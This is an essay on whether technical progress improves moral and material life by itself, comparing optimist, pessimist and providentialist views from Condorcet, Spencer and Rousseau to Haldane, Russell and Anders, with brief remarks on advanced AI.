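# Does technical progress improve human life by itself? The optimist, pessimist and providentialist answers, and what they mean for AI

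## The question and the three answers

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers, historians and theologians have argued about whether better tools also make people happier, wiser and more decent. Ian Barbour, a physicist and theologian, used the example of an isotope separator in the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, a survey of attitudes to technology from the early 1990s. The separator concentrates the form of uranium whose atoms split most readily, and its product can fuel a power station or go into a bomb. A country with such a machine can plainly do more than a country without one. It is much less clear whether its people will live better because of it and treat each other and their neighbours better, or what they would have to do to make sure of it.

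People who expect the improvement to follow by itself rely on three claims, each a link in one chain:

1. The welfare link: technical progress raises material welfare.
2. The character link: higher material welfare raises moral and intellectual life.
3. The automatic link: neither of these improvements needs a separate moral, political or spiritual effort.

Scientific, material and moral progress can occur together without one causing the others, and they can also diverge. J. B. Bury's *The Idea of Progress* (1920) quotes an 1863 letter in which the French chemist Marcellin Berthelot called them "three correlatives", all rising side by side. The economist Friedrich Hayek favoured trade as a source of progress, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, trade arguably brings material gains while doing moral harm, because it widens inequalities of wealth and status.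 An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who counts several goods as progress has to show that they support each other causally, or at least do not clash.

Bury thought that nobody could settle whether mankind is progressing. To know that civilisation is moving in a desirable direction, we would have to know its destination. Since nobody does, he classed belief in progress as an act of faith, like belief in personal immortality. His argument seems right about history as a whole, but less convincing about individual links in the chain from technical progress to better lives. We can ask whether cheap steel made people healthier, or whether rich countries treat prisoners better than poor ones, without any view on where civilisation will end up.

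### The terms

*Technical progress* is growth in what people can do with tools, machines and applied knowledge, whether or not the results are good, so the bomb counts as much as the power station. *Material welfare* covers health, length of life, income, safety and leisure. The list is narrow because people disagree about what counts as improvement in any wider sense. In *The Enticing Light of Progress* (2022), Helena Moradi tells how the elderly Rousseau was walking in a pasture he loved when he found a knitting factory in the middle of it and recoiled in disgust, whereas his old adversary Diderot might have asked for a tour. The two men might have disagreed about whether the factory was an improvement, but they could have agreed on how long its workers lived.

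*Moral progress* is lasting improvement in how people treat others, in the norms they accept, or in whom they count as mattering. One of these can improve without the others. Western societies now tend to accept that animals' interests matter, and many people find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still buy its products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as an example of better moral understanding without better motivation. *Intellectual maturity* is the ability to reason, judge evidence and choose ends well. Immanuel Kant had something similar in mind in 1784 when he described enlightenment as man's emergence from self-inflicted immaturity. Printing presses and computer networks can give people access to more information without improving their judgement.

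In the automatic link, an effort is "separate" if technical progress could have gone on without it. The only sign of moral advance Bury offered from the decades after 1851 was the abolition of slavery in America, which took a long war. Railways and telegraphs could have spread without that war, so it was a separate effort. Karl Marx's revolution is harder to classify. Marx held that a society's material and technological resources determine its other institutions in the long run, and that capitalism would give way to communism as a result. Readers who accept this theory can count the revolution as an effect of technical progress, while those who doubt it will see a separate political effort that may fail.

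### What "automatic" can mean

In its strongest sense, "automatic" means inevitable. Hegel and Marx both thought that a law of history drives mankind towards freedom whatever individuals choose. In 1851 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer used biology to argue that progress was inevitable. He claimed that all evil comes from a misfit between a living thing and its conditions, and that such misfits constantly correct themselves, so the arrival of the ideal man is as certain as death. Bury noted that this argument requires children to inherit the aptitudes their parents acquired, an idea biologists have since rejected. He also noted that most great civilisations of the past had stopped progressing and declined. Spencer himself did not consistently treat progress as inevitable. By 1884, as Moradi recounts, he was warning that it would halt abruptly if the authorities interfered with the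 free struggle for survival.

A weaker sense is "likely by default", meaning that improvement happens unless something large gets in the way. The encyclopedia article *Progress, the Idea of* describes this as the ordinary expectation in Western societies, where people supposed that, short of a cataclysm, their children would live happier and better lives. One war does not refute this view. The French statesman Turgot argued in 1750 that errors and even conquests could be part of a long-run improvement. But defenders of the view have to say how long a setback may last before it counts against the view, and few do.

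A weaker claim is that improvement is merely possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a reading of Kant, which scholars dispute, in which he thought that people could become free over time if they reasoned well and lived under good institutions, and treated nature's "plan" as a useful assumption that keeps hope alive. This is a respectable position, but improvement of this kind is not automatic. Someone who first claims that improvement is inevitable and later defends only its possibility has given up the claim that it happens automatically.

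Technical progress can also cause harm automatically. Barbour distinguishes strict determinism, which allows only one outcome, from a qualified kind, in which technical systems have strong tendencies that enough committed people could partly resist. A determinist of either kind can be hopeful or fearful, depending on where they think the systems are heading. A person can also dread the future without being a determinist, if they expect people to have good choices and miss them out of greed.

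### The three positions

Optimists hold that technical progress improves human life, including moral and intellectual life, by its own ordinary effects. They accept all three links. The classic example is the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote his history of the human mind during the Terror. Other writers use the word more loosely or more strictly. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, uses "optimist" for someone who thinks that people are much better off than ever before, largely thanks to technology, and that new inventions can repair much of the damage done by old ones. This view requires only the welfare link. Wauzzinski (1996), a Christian critic, is writing about people who expect technical innovation to bring complete human betterment, which is more than an optimist has to claim. Conditional optimists expect technical progress to be good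 on balance if certain institutions or choices are in place. They accept the welfare link and usually the character link, but reject the automatic link.

Pessimists hold that technical progress left to itself does harm or endangers people. Many of them accept much of the welfare link. The critics in the Oxford chapter, for example, admit that technology has improved living conditions but dispute how much better off people are as a result. Pessimists reject the character link because they think power grows faster than judgement and comfort does nothing to close the gap. They also reject the automatic link, but they disagree about whether a separate effort would work. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted a new ethic of caution that would give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss. Jacques Ellul, the French social critic, thought that the pursuit of efficiency in every part of life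 absorbs all opposition, and he offered almost no way out. Barbour objects that this kind of despair makes itself true, since people who believe that nothing can help will try nothing, an objection that applies to Ellul but not to Jonas.

Providentialists hold that technology serves a larger spiritual purpose and becomes a good only as people grow spiritually along with it. They can accept the link between technology and welfare, but they deny that welfare by itself improves character, because that growth has to come from the spirit. The English poet Robert Southey gave an early version of this answer in 1829. In a passage Bury quotes, he wrote that the progress of knowledge and the spread of Christianity would together bring about something like Utopia, once people became "Christian in reality as well as in name". A century later, the philosopher Henri Bergson called for a larger soul to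 match mankind's body, which technology had enlarged.

"Providentialist" is a label of convenience. The people it covers mostly use other names, often those of their churches or schools of thought, and they disagree about whether the good outcome is assured or only offered. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, trusted in a cosmic process that rises towards God and takes humanity and its technology with it. Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch engineer and Calvinist, thought that modern people had made technology their saviour and ended up enslaved to it. He believed technology could still have a magnificent future, but only if people turned to seek God's Kingdom and received it as a gift. Schuurman clearly rejects the idea that technical progress improves life by itself. Teilhard is closer to the optimists than he looks, because he expected the process that produces the machines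 to produce the spiritual growth as well. Barbour complains that Teilhard hardly considered the economic power and self-interest that steer technology, and that Schuurman gave few examples of what a redeemed technology would be like. Both complaints concern the same gap, which is the lack of an account of how spiritual change in people would change the design of machines.

Writers disagree about whether Providence is compatible with progress. Texas Tech University's course notes, *The Idea of Progress*, explain that in Christian sacred history the plan is God's and depends on his will rather than on human effort. Bury concluded that Providence and progress are rival ideas. He thought progress had to be the necessary outcome of human nature, since an outside will could always stop guaranteeing it. The sociologist Robert Nisbet, in *Confusion Over the Meanings of Progress*, calls it a misconception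 that Christian thinkers had no idea of progress before the late seventeenth century. Southey held both ideas without difficulty.

### Barbour's classification

Barbour sorted much of the same literature by what technology does to people. His "liberator" group included writers such as the engineer Samuel Florman, who granted that technology has bad side effects but expected more technology to deal with them. His "threat" group included Ellul, Jonas and others who feared a uniform, impersonal society that nobody controls. He favoured the third group, "instrument of power", whose writers he called contextualists. They think a technology's effects depend on who designs it, who owns it and where people use it.

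He gives two good examples. Late nineteenth-century inventors built many kinds of bicycle, with different wheels and seats for racers, workers and holidaymakers, and technical necessity did not determine which design won. In the 1960s Western experts advised India and Bangladesh to import large drilling rigs and diesel pumps for their wells. By 1975 two thirds of the pumps had broken down, because the people who used them had neither the skills nor the maintenance networks to keep them running. So even the welfare link can fail without ordinary efforts such as training and maintenance.

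Barbour's scheme is better for showing the politics of technology: who paid for a design, who gained, and who could have chosen otherwise. Most contextualists are optimists on the condition that the public controls technology, but calling them only conditional optimists hides how much they share with the pessimists. However, Barbour's headings separate the religious writers. Teilhard is under liberator, Schuurman is under instrument of power, and Ellul, who judged technology by the Bible and left the outcome in God's hands, is under threat. Sorting people by what they think must be added to technology puts Teilhard and Schuurman together, but it leaves Ellul with the pessimists because he did not spell out how faith would turn technology to good. Under this sorting, faith alone does not make someone a providentialist. The Jesuit Norris Clarke described liberation from bondage to nature as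 already a victory of spirit over matter, which is the optimist's view in religious language.

Oxford University Press' chapter takes a different middle position, the "critical" approach, which judges each technology on its own merits and doesn't generalise, just as a restaurant critic would find it pointless to review all the world's restaurants collectively. This is sound advice for someone deciding about a particular machine, but it leaves the general question open, because one can still ask whether people eat better in a town with more restaurants.

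### A short chronology

Confidence in general progress took hold in eighteenth-century France, where Turgot and Condorcet expected science and political freedom to strengthen each other. Only a small educated minority shared it. According to Moradi, when an early hot-air balloon came down outside Paris, peasants attacked it with pitchforks, believing the moon had fallen.

The belief spread in the nineteenth century, once people could see steamships, gas light and railways for themselves. Its great public occasion was the London Exhibition of 1851. Prince Albert, who originated the Exhibition, said in a speech the year before that modern invention was abolishing distance and leading towards the unity of mankind. He expected railways and telegraphs to improve relations between nations directly, by putting them in touch, rather than by first improving welfare. Bury observed seventy years later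 that the same communications had changed the methods of warfare instead of bringing peace.

The war of 1914 badly damaged belief in progress. In January 1920 Bury wrote that six years earlier many people would have considered the collapse of western civilisation from within almost fantastic, but that they now felt much less confident. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued over what science would do to mankind, and in 1945 the atomic bomb made that argument more urgent. In *The Idea of Progress*, an address to American historians, Fay (1947) said that no one could prove scientifically that the bomb was progress in a desirable direction. He said the same of birth control and the New Deal, so his point was more about the limits of proof than about the bomb.

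For much of the later twentieth century, philosophers treated the idea of progress as naive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has revived in the last decade or so in a modest form, which holds that progress is possible, local and reversible. Advanced AI has now brought the old question back. The term here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. Earlier machines took over lifting, calculating and carrying messages, but left people to decide what to do with the results. Advanced AI would also make some of those decisions, a possibility that the optimists, pessimists and providentialists of earlier centuries did not consider when they worked out their answers.

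## The optimist case: better tools make better lives and better people

Optimists have to explain how a better plough or a faster printing press could make anyone kinder. The fullest early explanation is Condorcet's *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of his history of the human mind, which appeared in English in 1796, two years after he died in a revolutionary jail. Condorcet began by arguing that a philosopher can forecast mankind's future from its past, with as much confidence as the observations allow. He reasoned that general laws govern nature, and he saw no reason why they should not also govern the growth of our intellectual and moral faculties.

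Condorcet hoped for equality between nations, equality within each nation, and a real improvement in human beings. He meant less by "perfectibility" than the English word suggests. Keith Michael Baker, who retranslated the chapter for *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), mostly preferred words like "betterment". Condorcet explained that an "indefinite" increase, in the length of life for example, could approach a limit for ever without reaching it, or could eventually pass any given figure. He admitted that nobody knew which kind human improvement would be.

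### How comfort and knowledge might make people better

Condorcet's first mechanism is relief from want. Better farming and machinery would let a smaller piece of land feed more people, with less labour from each. But he saw that higher output alone would not make working families secure, because a labourer's income stops when he dies. So he proposed a common fund, based on the mathematics of life expectancy, in which the savings of people who died early would support those who lived to old age, as well as widows and children. This would spare families the periodic ruin that he called a constant source of corruption and depravity. People with some security and schooling would also have time to examine their own conduct. He concluded that prosperity naturally disposes people to humanity, benevolence and justice.

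This is plausible for theft and other crimes of need, but less so for the wrongs that comfortable people commit. Condorcet himself gave the best example when he described European officials who went to the colonies to grow rich by robbery and treachery, then came home to buy titles. They did not act out of need. He expected political changes, namely free trade and better laws, to stop such behaviour by removing the privileges behind it.

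Trade is also his second mechanism. He expected that as nations came to need each other's goods, each would welcome foreigners for its own advantage and the old causes of hatred would gradually disappear. People would eventually regard war as they regard assassination. In the nineteenth century the telegraph made this hope more vivid. Jason Crawford's *How technocracy made us doubt progress* quotes an observer who called an ocean cable "a living, fleshy bond between severed portions of the human family".

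The hope combines two ideas. The first is that traders may keep the peace because war is bad for business, which requires no change of heart. The second is that contact may lead people to care about strangers, which would be moral progress. Condorcet's evidence for the second idea is mixed. By his own account, Europeans at first won respect in Africa and Asia through commerce, then destroyed that respect with monopolies and bloody contempt for people of another colour or creed. He predicted that growing sugar cane in Africa would end the slave trade. The British trade ended instead when Parliament abolished it in 1807, after a twenty-year campaign. He also wrote, with no sign of alarm, that some of the peoples whom civilised nations pushed back might disappear.

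His third mechanism is the spread of knowledge. The full book, *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*, opens one of its ten epochs with the invention of printing. In the final chapter Condorcet describes a loop in which scientists find shorter proofs, which make teaching easier, and better teaching produces more scientists. A young man leaving school could already know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. Yet Condorcet reckoned that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one talented person in fifty received the instruction they needed. He wanted universal schooling, tables showing the connections between many facts at a glance, and a language of signs that students could learn along with each science, as they learn algebra.

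Condorcet distinguished information from intellectual maturity. He wanted schooling to teach people to judge their own actions, see through quacks, and choose and watch their rulers. He thought it would also make them more virtuous, because he believed that mistakes about one's own interest were the most frequent cause of harmful conduct. If that is right, moral science should improve conduct just as physics improves machines. The analogy is weak, though. An engineer who learns why bridges fall already wants the bridge to stand, but someone can understand what fairness requires and still prefer to keep the money. Condorcet's answer was that good laws would bring private and common interests together so that virtue required less sacrifice, which means his argument again depends on legislators as well as teachers.

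The last mechanism is repair, in which more technology solves the problems that technology causes. Condorcet used it to answer the most serious objection he considered, that plenty would increase the population until food ran out, and mankind would then decline or alternate forever between good times and bad. He replied that the danger was remote and that nobody could say how far techniques for turning matter into food might advance. He added that by then people would limit births because they would understand their duty to give children happiness and not merely existence. The first half of this reply is technical, but the second assumes that reason and morals will have kept up with science, which is the point in dispute. Thomas Malthus named Condorcet in the title of his 1798 essay on population and attacked both halves.

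The repair argument is still popular. When a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, about climate change in 2019, he replied that with enough ingenuity "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher gives a more careful version in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and by 2011 computer-aided design had cut the weight to 12.75 grams. Optimists see this as part of a trend towards using less material for the same product. Critics answer that total material use often still rises, because people buy so many more cans.

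Fixing the harm a technology causes can also depend on political action. Crawford mentions the match factories whose phosphorus destroyed workers' jawbones. Chemists had a safer substitute by 1898, but many manufacturers kept using the cheaper poison until a treaty in 1906 and national laws forced them to change.

### Spencer's argument that progress is a necessity

Condorcet relied on schools, insurance funds, new laws and equal rights for women, and he expected the growth of knowledge to bring them all about. Readers who doubt that knowledge would do this will find him closer to the conditional optimists than his reputation suggests. Herbert Spencer was a purer optimist. In the chapter "The Evanescence of Evil" in *Social Statics* (1851), he set out to prove that human imperfection must vanish.

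Spencer's proof starts from the idea that all evil is a misfit between a creature and its conditions. A creature that doesn't fit its conditions must have too much or too little of some faculty. A faculty shrinks when circumstances leave it idle and grows when they demand much of it, so every excess or deficiency must correct itself in time. Early humans had to prey on others to survive, but people in a settled, trading society have less use for aggression and constantly need sympathy. Spencer concludes that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity".

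As Bury saw, Spencer's proof assumes that children inherit aptitudes their parents acquired. They do not, so the proof fails. Condorcet had suggested something similar, but only as a conjecture at the end of his chapter, and his other arguments do not depend on it. Even if acquired aptitudes were inherited, Spencer's proof would still be flawed, because a creature adapted to its circumstances need not be good. In a society that rewards cruelty, the same process would produce cruel people. Spencer came close to accepting this. According to *From Optimism to Pessimism*, an essay on his career, he thought slavery wrong in absolute terms but a necessary stage of progress, because conquerors had previously killed their captives instead of enslaving them.

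In keeping with his theory, Spencer thought the state should protect individual rights and do nothing else. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* explains, this meant it should not provide schooling or care for the poor. On this view, Condorcet's programme would have been a mistake, because deliberate efforts at improvement can only hinder progress.

Spencer became less certain as he got older. A passage from 1882 in the Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #55* describes two possible futures for Europe. An accident might set off wars lasting a generation and bring back coercive government, or a long peace might bind the nations through trade until they lost the habit of fighting. When he prepared *Social Statics, abridged and revised* in 1892, he changed the old chapter heading to "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil". This was a large concession,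 because a tendency for evil to diminish can stop or reverse.

### The argument in numbered premises

Modern optimists seldom claim necessity. To see what they do claim, it helps to put the argument in order, as Danaher does. In slightly simplified form it goes:

1. If the good probably prevails over the bad, now or in future, and technology probably plays a key role in this, then techno-optimism is the right stance.
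2. Facts: certain things are probably true of the present or the future.
3. Values: certain standards are the right ones for judging those facts.
4. Evaluation: by those standards, the good probably prevails.
5. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in making this so.
6. So techno-optimism is the right stance.

Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is Danaher's main example of how to fill in the premises. Pinker argues that life has improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years by many standards, including length of life, child mortality, poverty, equal rights, democracy and happiness. Danaher calls this strategy "pluralistic overwhelm". A critic who rejects one standard, such as income, still has to deal with the rest. Using many standards also helps answer the objection that people get used to every gain and want more. That may well be true of how satisfied people feel,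 but surviving measles still benefits a child even when everyone expects it.

The optimist's distinctive claim is that technology deserves the credit for these improvements. Every fact on Pinker's list could be true even if the credit belonged to trade unions, public health officers or the vote. Danaher grades optimists partly by how much credit they give to technology. Strong optimists think technology is necessary and sufficient for the good to prevail, and that the good certainly will. Weak optimists think technology is important but insufficient, and that a good outcome is merely possible. Only the strong version holds that technology improves life by itself, and Danaher rejects it because inventions need people to make them and because some inventions, such as bombs, are harmful.

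He adds that a society needs ways to produce ideas, select among them, and turn the selected ones into working things. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what is popular, and scientific institutions what can be tested. None of them selects specifically for what makes life go well. Pinker credits reason, science and humanism as the deeper causes and inventions as the more immediate ones, so he is a conditional optimist by the definitions used here.

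If the values premise lists only health and income, the argument can show at most that technology makes people better off. To show that it also makes them better people, an optimist has to add conduct to the list and defend the technology premise separately for conduct. A vaccine's effect on child mortality is easier to trace than any effect it might have on honesty.

In a 2022 reply to Danaher, the philosopher Peter Königs objected to the argument's definition of optimism. He thought someone who expects technology to make the world much better is plainly an optimist, even if they have never asked whether good outweighs bad overall. He instead defined optimists as people who judge technology's possible outcomes favourable overall, after weighing how likely and how desirable each one is. He imagined a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction.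 Someone who accepts those figures expects a good result but is still a pessimist about that technology.

Königs's definition seems more useful for deciding whether to welcome an invention. It also exposes a weakness in arguments from a good record, because a long run of improvements is weak evidence that a rare disaster will not happen. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* similarly argues that technology's power has made straightforward optimism outdated over the last century.

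Danaher ends with a modest defence of optimism. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that technology could help the good prevail if people choose sound goals and build the right institutions. He also thinks that holding this belief makes people more likely to try. He cites studies of individuals, including patients with HIV or breast cancer, who tended to do better if they believed they could influence what happened to them. But following a treatment plan is very different from getting eight billion people to agree on one. Confidence that an invention will turn up may also make people less willing to act, so Danaher insists that the belief must come with effort.

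### Why the nineteenth-century version failed

The inevitabilist and the conditional optimist can agree about every improvement so far and still expect different futures. In 1910 the journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because an invader can destroy wealth based on credit and contract but cannot seize it. He concluded that lasting peace was possible. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie went much further. He began his letters to Spencer "Dear Master Teacher", according to History Today's *Herbert Spencer and 'Inevitable' Progress*, and when he dedicated the Peace Palace at The Hague in 1913 he declared the end of war "as certain to come, and come soon, as day follows night". The war that began the next year proved Carnegie wrong. It did not disprove Angell's economic argument, but it showed that governments will go to war even when it is unprofitable.

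Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to revive belief in progress, partly blames the collapse of the older optimism on the assumption that social progress would keep pace with material progress. He thinks the mistake was understandable in 1910, after four decades of relative peace in which slavery had ended in the West and representative government was replacing monarchy. The industries behind that material progress then produced machine guns and poison gas.

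The other error was technocracy, or rule by technical experts. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, had made factories more efficient by having managers prescribe the one best way to do each job. In 1911 he proposed running churches, universities and government departments on the same principles. After the world wars, governments tried to rescue progress by putting it under central control. The US Federal Register, which publishes official rules, had 2,620 pages in its first year, 1936, and more than ten times as many by 1972. The next generation saw experts use statistical models to plan the bombing of Vietnam, and turned against both technology and its managers.

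One of the two errors Crawford identifies is the assumption that morals would keep pace with machines. They did not, so technical progress does not automatically improve human life. The other error, technocracy, helps to explain why people stopped believing in progress, but it doesn't show that they were right to stop. It is a problem for conditional optimists, because many intelligent people in the 1930s were sure they knew which institutions would turn technology to good.

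### Improved technology for what?

According to The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (2011), the American historian Leo Marx thought optimists had forgotten their original purpose. In the early United States, people valued machinery as a means to a just, republican society. By the late nineteenth century, they had come to treat better technology as progress itself. Marx also blamed the word "technology", which encouraged people to imagine a single independent force driving social change, when there were many tools with many owners. So when someone boasts of improved technology, he wanted us to ask what the improvement is for.

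Optimists can reply that the best of them do have an answer. Condorcet wanted equality and freedom from priests and tyrants, and he judged the useful arts by how well they served those ends. Pinker counts surviving children and democracies rather than gadgets. Marx's criticism applies better to people who measure a country's progress by its miles of railway or the speed of its computers.

However, once optimists name justice or self-government as the goal, they have to show that technology promotes it, and evidence about cans and crop yields doesn't help them do that. Danaher's point about selection also supports Marx. If profit determines which inventions succeed in the market, a society can become very good at making things without anyone deciding what they are for.

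### Providence without God

The German philosopher Karl Löwith raised a deeper objection, about the source of the optimists' confidence. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he argued that modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form. Jews and Christians had learned to see history as one story moving towards a fulfilment that God had promised. Löwith thought Condorcet and his successors kept this story and its happy ending but removed God from it.

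Hans Blumenberg disagreed in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He pointed out that Christians expected history to be ended from outside, while believers in progress expect a process they can already see to continue. He traced the idea of progress to astronomy, which needed observations from many generations, and to the seventeenth-century quarrel over whether modern writers could surpass the ancients. Crawford's history supports him. Europeans began to doubt that the ancients had known everything when explorers reached a continent missing from the classical texts, and Newton's physics settled the matter. Blumenberg conceded that Christianity had left people expecting an explanation of the meaning of all history, and that believers in progress later overreached by trying to meet that expectation.

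The two main optimist texts give some support to both Löwith and Blumenberg. Condorcet argued from the regularity of nature, as Blumenberg would expect. But on his last page he sounds like a believer facing death, calling the prospect of a liberated mankind an asylum where the memory of his persecutors could not follow him. Spencer fits Löwith's view more easily. In "The Divine Idea", the chapter after "The Evanescence of Evil", he took human happiness to be God's purpose, so his idea of progress still depended on God.

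If Löwith were right, the optimist would lose the assurance that history as a whole must end well, but would keep the welfare link and any version of the character link that rests on evidence about how people behave. A belief can have a religious origin and still be true, and the evidence that clean water saves lives would be just as good. The assurance would go because it rested on a promise from God, which neither Condorcet's laws of nature nor Spencer's biology can replace. Conditional optimists never relied on that assurance. Inevitabilists would have to find another reason for it or admit that they hold it on faith, in which case providentialists could fairly ask why they had given up the God who made the promise.

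## The pessimist case: power grows faster than judgement

Pessimists disagree about what can be done when power grows faster than judgement. Some think people can still change the course of technology, but must do it soon. Others think it is too late, either because the technical system is now beyond human control or because human beings don't change. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI, are in the first group. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth is closer to those who think technology is beyond human control.

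### Rousseau against the learned

In 1750 the Academy of Dijon awarded its prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Rousseau won with *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, which argued that it had corrupted them. He thought morals declined as learning advanced, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. Most of his evidence is a list of defeated peoples. Egypt gave birth to philosophy and soon fell to the Persians. Athens was known for its orators and fell to the Macedonians. China gave its highest offices to men of letters, but the Tartars still conquered it. He contrasted these peoples with the early Persians, the Scythians, the Germans and the Spartans, who were poor, unlearned and hard to defeat.

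Rousseau's historical argument is weak. He repeatedly treats losing a war as a sign of bad morals, which it is not, and Sparta, which he calls a republic of demigods, lived off the labour of helots held in bondage. Even where learning and vice did grow together, wealth could have caused both.

Rousseau's account of how learning corrupts people is better, and it doesn't depend on what happened to Egypt. He says human nature was no better before manners became an art, but people could see through one another, which spared them many vices. Politeness then made it easier to hide what they were like. Schools taught pupils to argue so cleverly that nobody else could tell truth from error. Above all, society gave a thousand prizes for fine speeches and none for fine actions, so people worked at what won applause. This is also a problem for Condorcet, who expected schooling to make people more virtuous,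 because a swindler can use a good education just as well as an honest person can.

By "sciences and arts" Rousseau meant astronomy, geometry, philosophy, poetry and painting; machines were not his main subject. He even suggested that a bad poet might have become an important textile manufacturer, though he later recoiled from a knitting factory. The one modern device he plainly feared was the printing press, because it would preserve the writings of Hobbes and Spinoza for ever.

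### Haldane and Russell

After the First World War, pessimists worried less about how knowledge affects character and more about the power it gives people. Haldane (1923) began *Daedalus or Science and the Future* with a battle he had seen in 1915. The smoke from the shells was so huge, and the men so few and small, that the men looked like servants of the explosions. In the paper, which he read to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, he fairly stated the case against science, that man armed with it may be like a baby armed with a box of matches.

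Haldane answered by pointing to the newspapers. For centuries idealists had said that wars must stop, but nobody listened as long as there was any alternative. Then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments had to set up the League of Nations, which he saw as the nucleus of an international government. He concluded that applied science tends to magnify injustices until people can no longer bear them, and that the average man, whom no prophet or poet could move, then puts an end to the evil.

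He expected the same in industry. As industries come to depend on each other, a stoppage in one paralyses a dozen more, so owners will start to prefer steady production to maximum production. They might even hand key industries over to the workers to have fewer strikes. None of this requires anyone to become kinder, because injustice would cost the owners too much.

Haldane thought it might take another world war or two to convince most people, and that in the next one nobody would be safe behind the front line. If that war wrecked the chance of a world organisation, mankind would have to wait a couple of thousand years for another. He called that delay negligible to a student of geology, though he admitted that one can only take so broad a view for short periods.

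Haldane also thought that morals would have to change, because a change in the scale of human power turns good actions into bad ones. Patriotism did less harm when weapons were weaker. Resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, and then it became an offence. So he thought the prospect was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He would adjust it by waiting until the damage is obvious, which gives little warning of new dangers. He himself doubted that induced radioactivity had a commercial future, less than twenty years before the first nuclear reactor.

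The next year Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that long experience of statesmen and governments had made him sceptical. In the Greek myth, Daedalus teaches his son Icarus to fly, and the boy's rashness kills him. Russell's central claim was that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully. This is a gain if the purposes are good, but he thought that in his own time they were mainly evil.

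Russell's argument starts from instinct. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, and dogs overeat because they inherited the hunger without the scarcity. Humans likewise inherited a taste for rivalry, and industry has given them far more to fight with. He thought people had used the extra output of industry first to support a larger population, then to live more comfortably, and then to wage war. The labour that machines freed from producing necessities went into armies and munitions, and into the schools and newspapers that taught patriotism. If he was right, material welfare does not lead to better conduct, because people use the surplus to pursue their quarrels.

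Science also made it easier for a government to direct a whole country from the centre and shape its opinions, through railways, telegraphs and cheap newspapers. Russell proposed a measure of this, the "intensity of organisation", which is the proportion of a person's acts that follow from the orders or advice of some group. For a community, it is the average across its members. A railwayman who strikes when his union decides, votes for one of two party candidates and sends his children to a state school scores much higher than an illiterate peasant farmer.

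Russell thought an industrial world needed more organisation, but he worried that it stopped at national borders. If businessmen wanted only money, they would have formed international trusts long ago, but he thought rivalry was the stronger motive. In the same way, two football teams could score far more goals by helping each other, but nobody would want to play like that. Rivalry also explains why Norman Angell's proof that conquest was unprofitable did not prevent war in 1914.

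### What each of them needs

Haldane is right only if the harm reaches people who can stop it and who survive to learn from it. Russell's argument assumes that human motives stay much the same while human power grows, and that the new power goes to rulers rather than to the people they rule. The two conflict over whether the average man will be able to rebel, as Haldane's argument requires. Russell imagined a state whose doctors inject the children of the powerful with a disposition to command, and the children of workers with a disposition to obey. The victims of injustice in such a state would never find it intolerable, so they would not rebel. Russell admitted that the theory of glands behind this example was shaky, but his argument assumed only that some way of controlling emotion would be found. American advertisers were already hiring psychologists to teach them how to produce irrational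 belief.

Russell had a second answer to Haldane, who had imagined selective breeding that gave the world better music and fewer thieves. Russell wrote that reformers always imagine people like themselves running their reform, but once they win, the average official runs it. He thought such an official would choose prime ministers and bishops as parents.

Events since then partly support both men. The League failed, and in the Second World War bombers put civilians in the front line, as Haldane had predicted. Governments then founded the United Nations, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Haldane could fairly say that fear has restrained governments where preaching had failed. But this happened without the world government that both thought necessary, and nobody knows how much of it was luck. Haldane's mechanism also works badly for victims who have no power over the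 people harming them, such as colonial subjects or farm animals, and it doesn't work if people can't recover from the first disaster.

Russell explains those cases better. His weak point is the claim that power mostly serves evil purposes. By his own account, medicine had been the most effective of the sciences that study man, through sanitation and the control of malaria and yellow fever, and governments had a large part in that. His argument that an invention's effects depend on who controls it is more defensible, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since argued the same about machines and wages.

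### Making more than we can imagine

Russell blamed bad passions, but the German philosopher Günther Anders thought that people with no ill will could do just as much damage. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he described a "Promethean gap": people can make far more than they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a moment, but none of the crew can picture or grieve for more than a few of the dead. So the ordinary inhibition against killing may weaken as the number of victims rises. The division of labour makes this worse, because someone who spends the day making valves sees only the valves and not what they are for.

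The best reply is that people don't have to feel a number to act on it. An engineer who can't picture ten thousand tonnes can still work out whether a bridge will carry them. Calculation and rules can partly replace imagination, as they already do in insurance and public health. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though nobody could picture a nuclear war. However, much of the public alarm before the treaty was about radioactive strontium in children's milk and teeth, which any parent can picture, so Anders could have used the same example to support his view.

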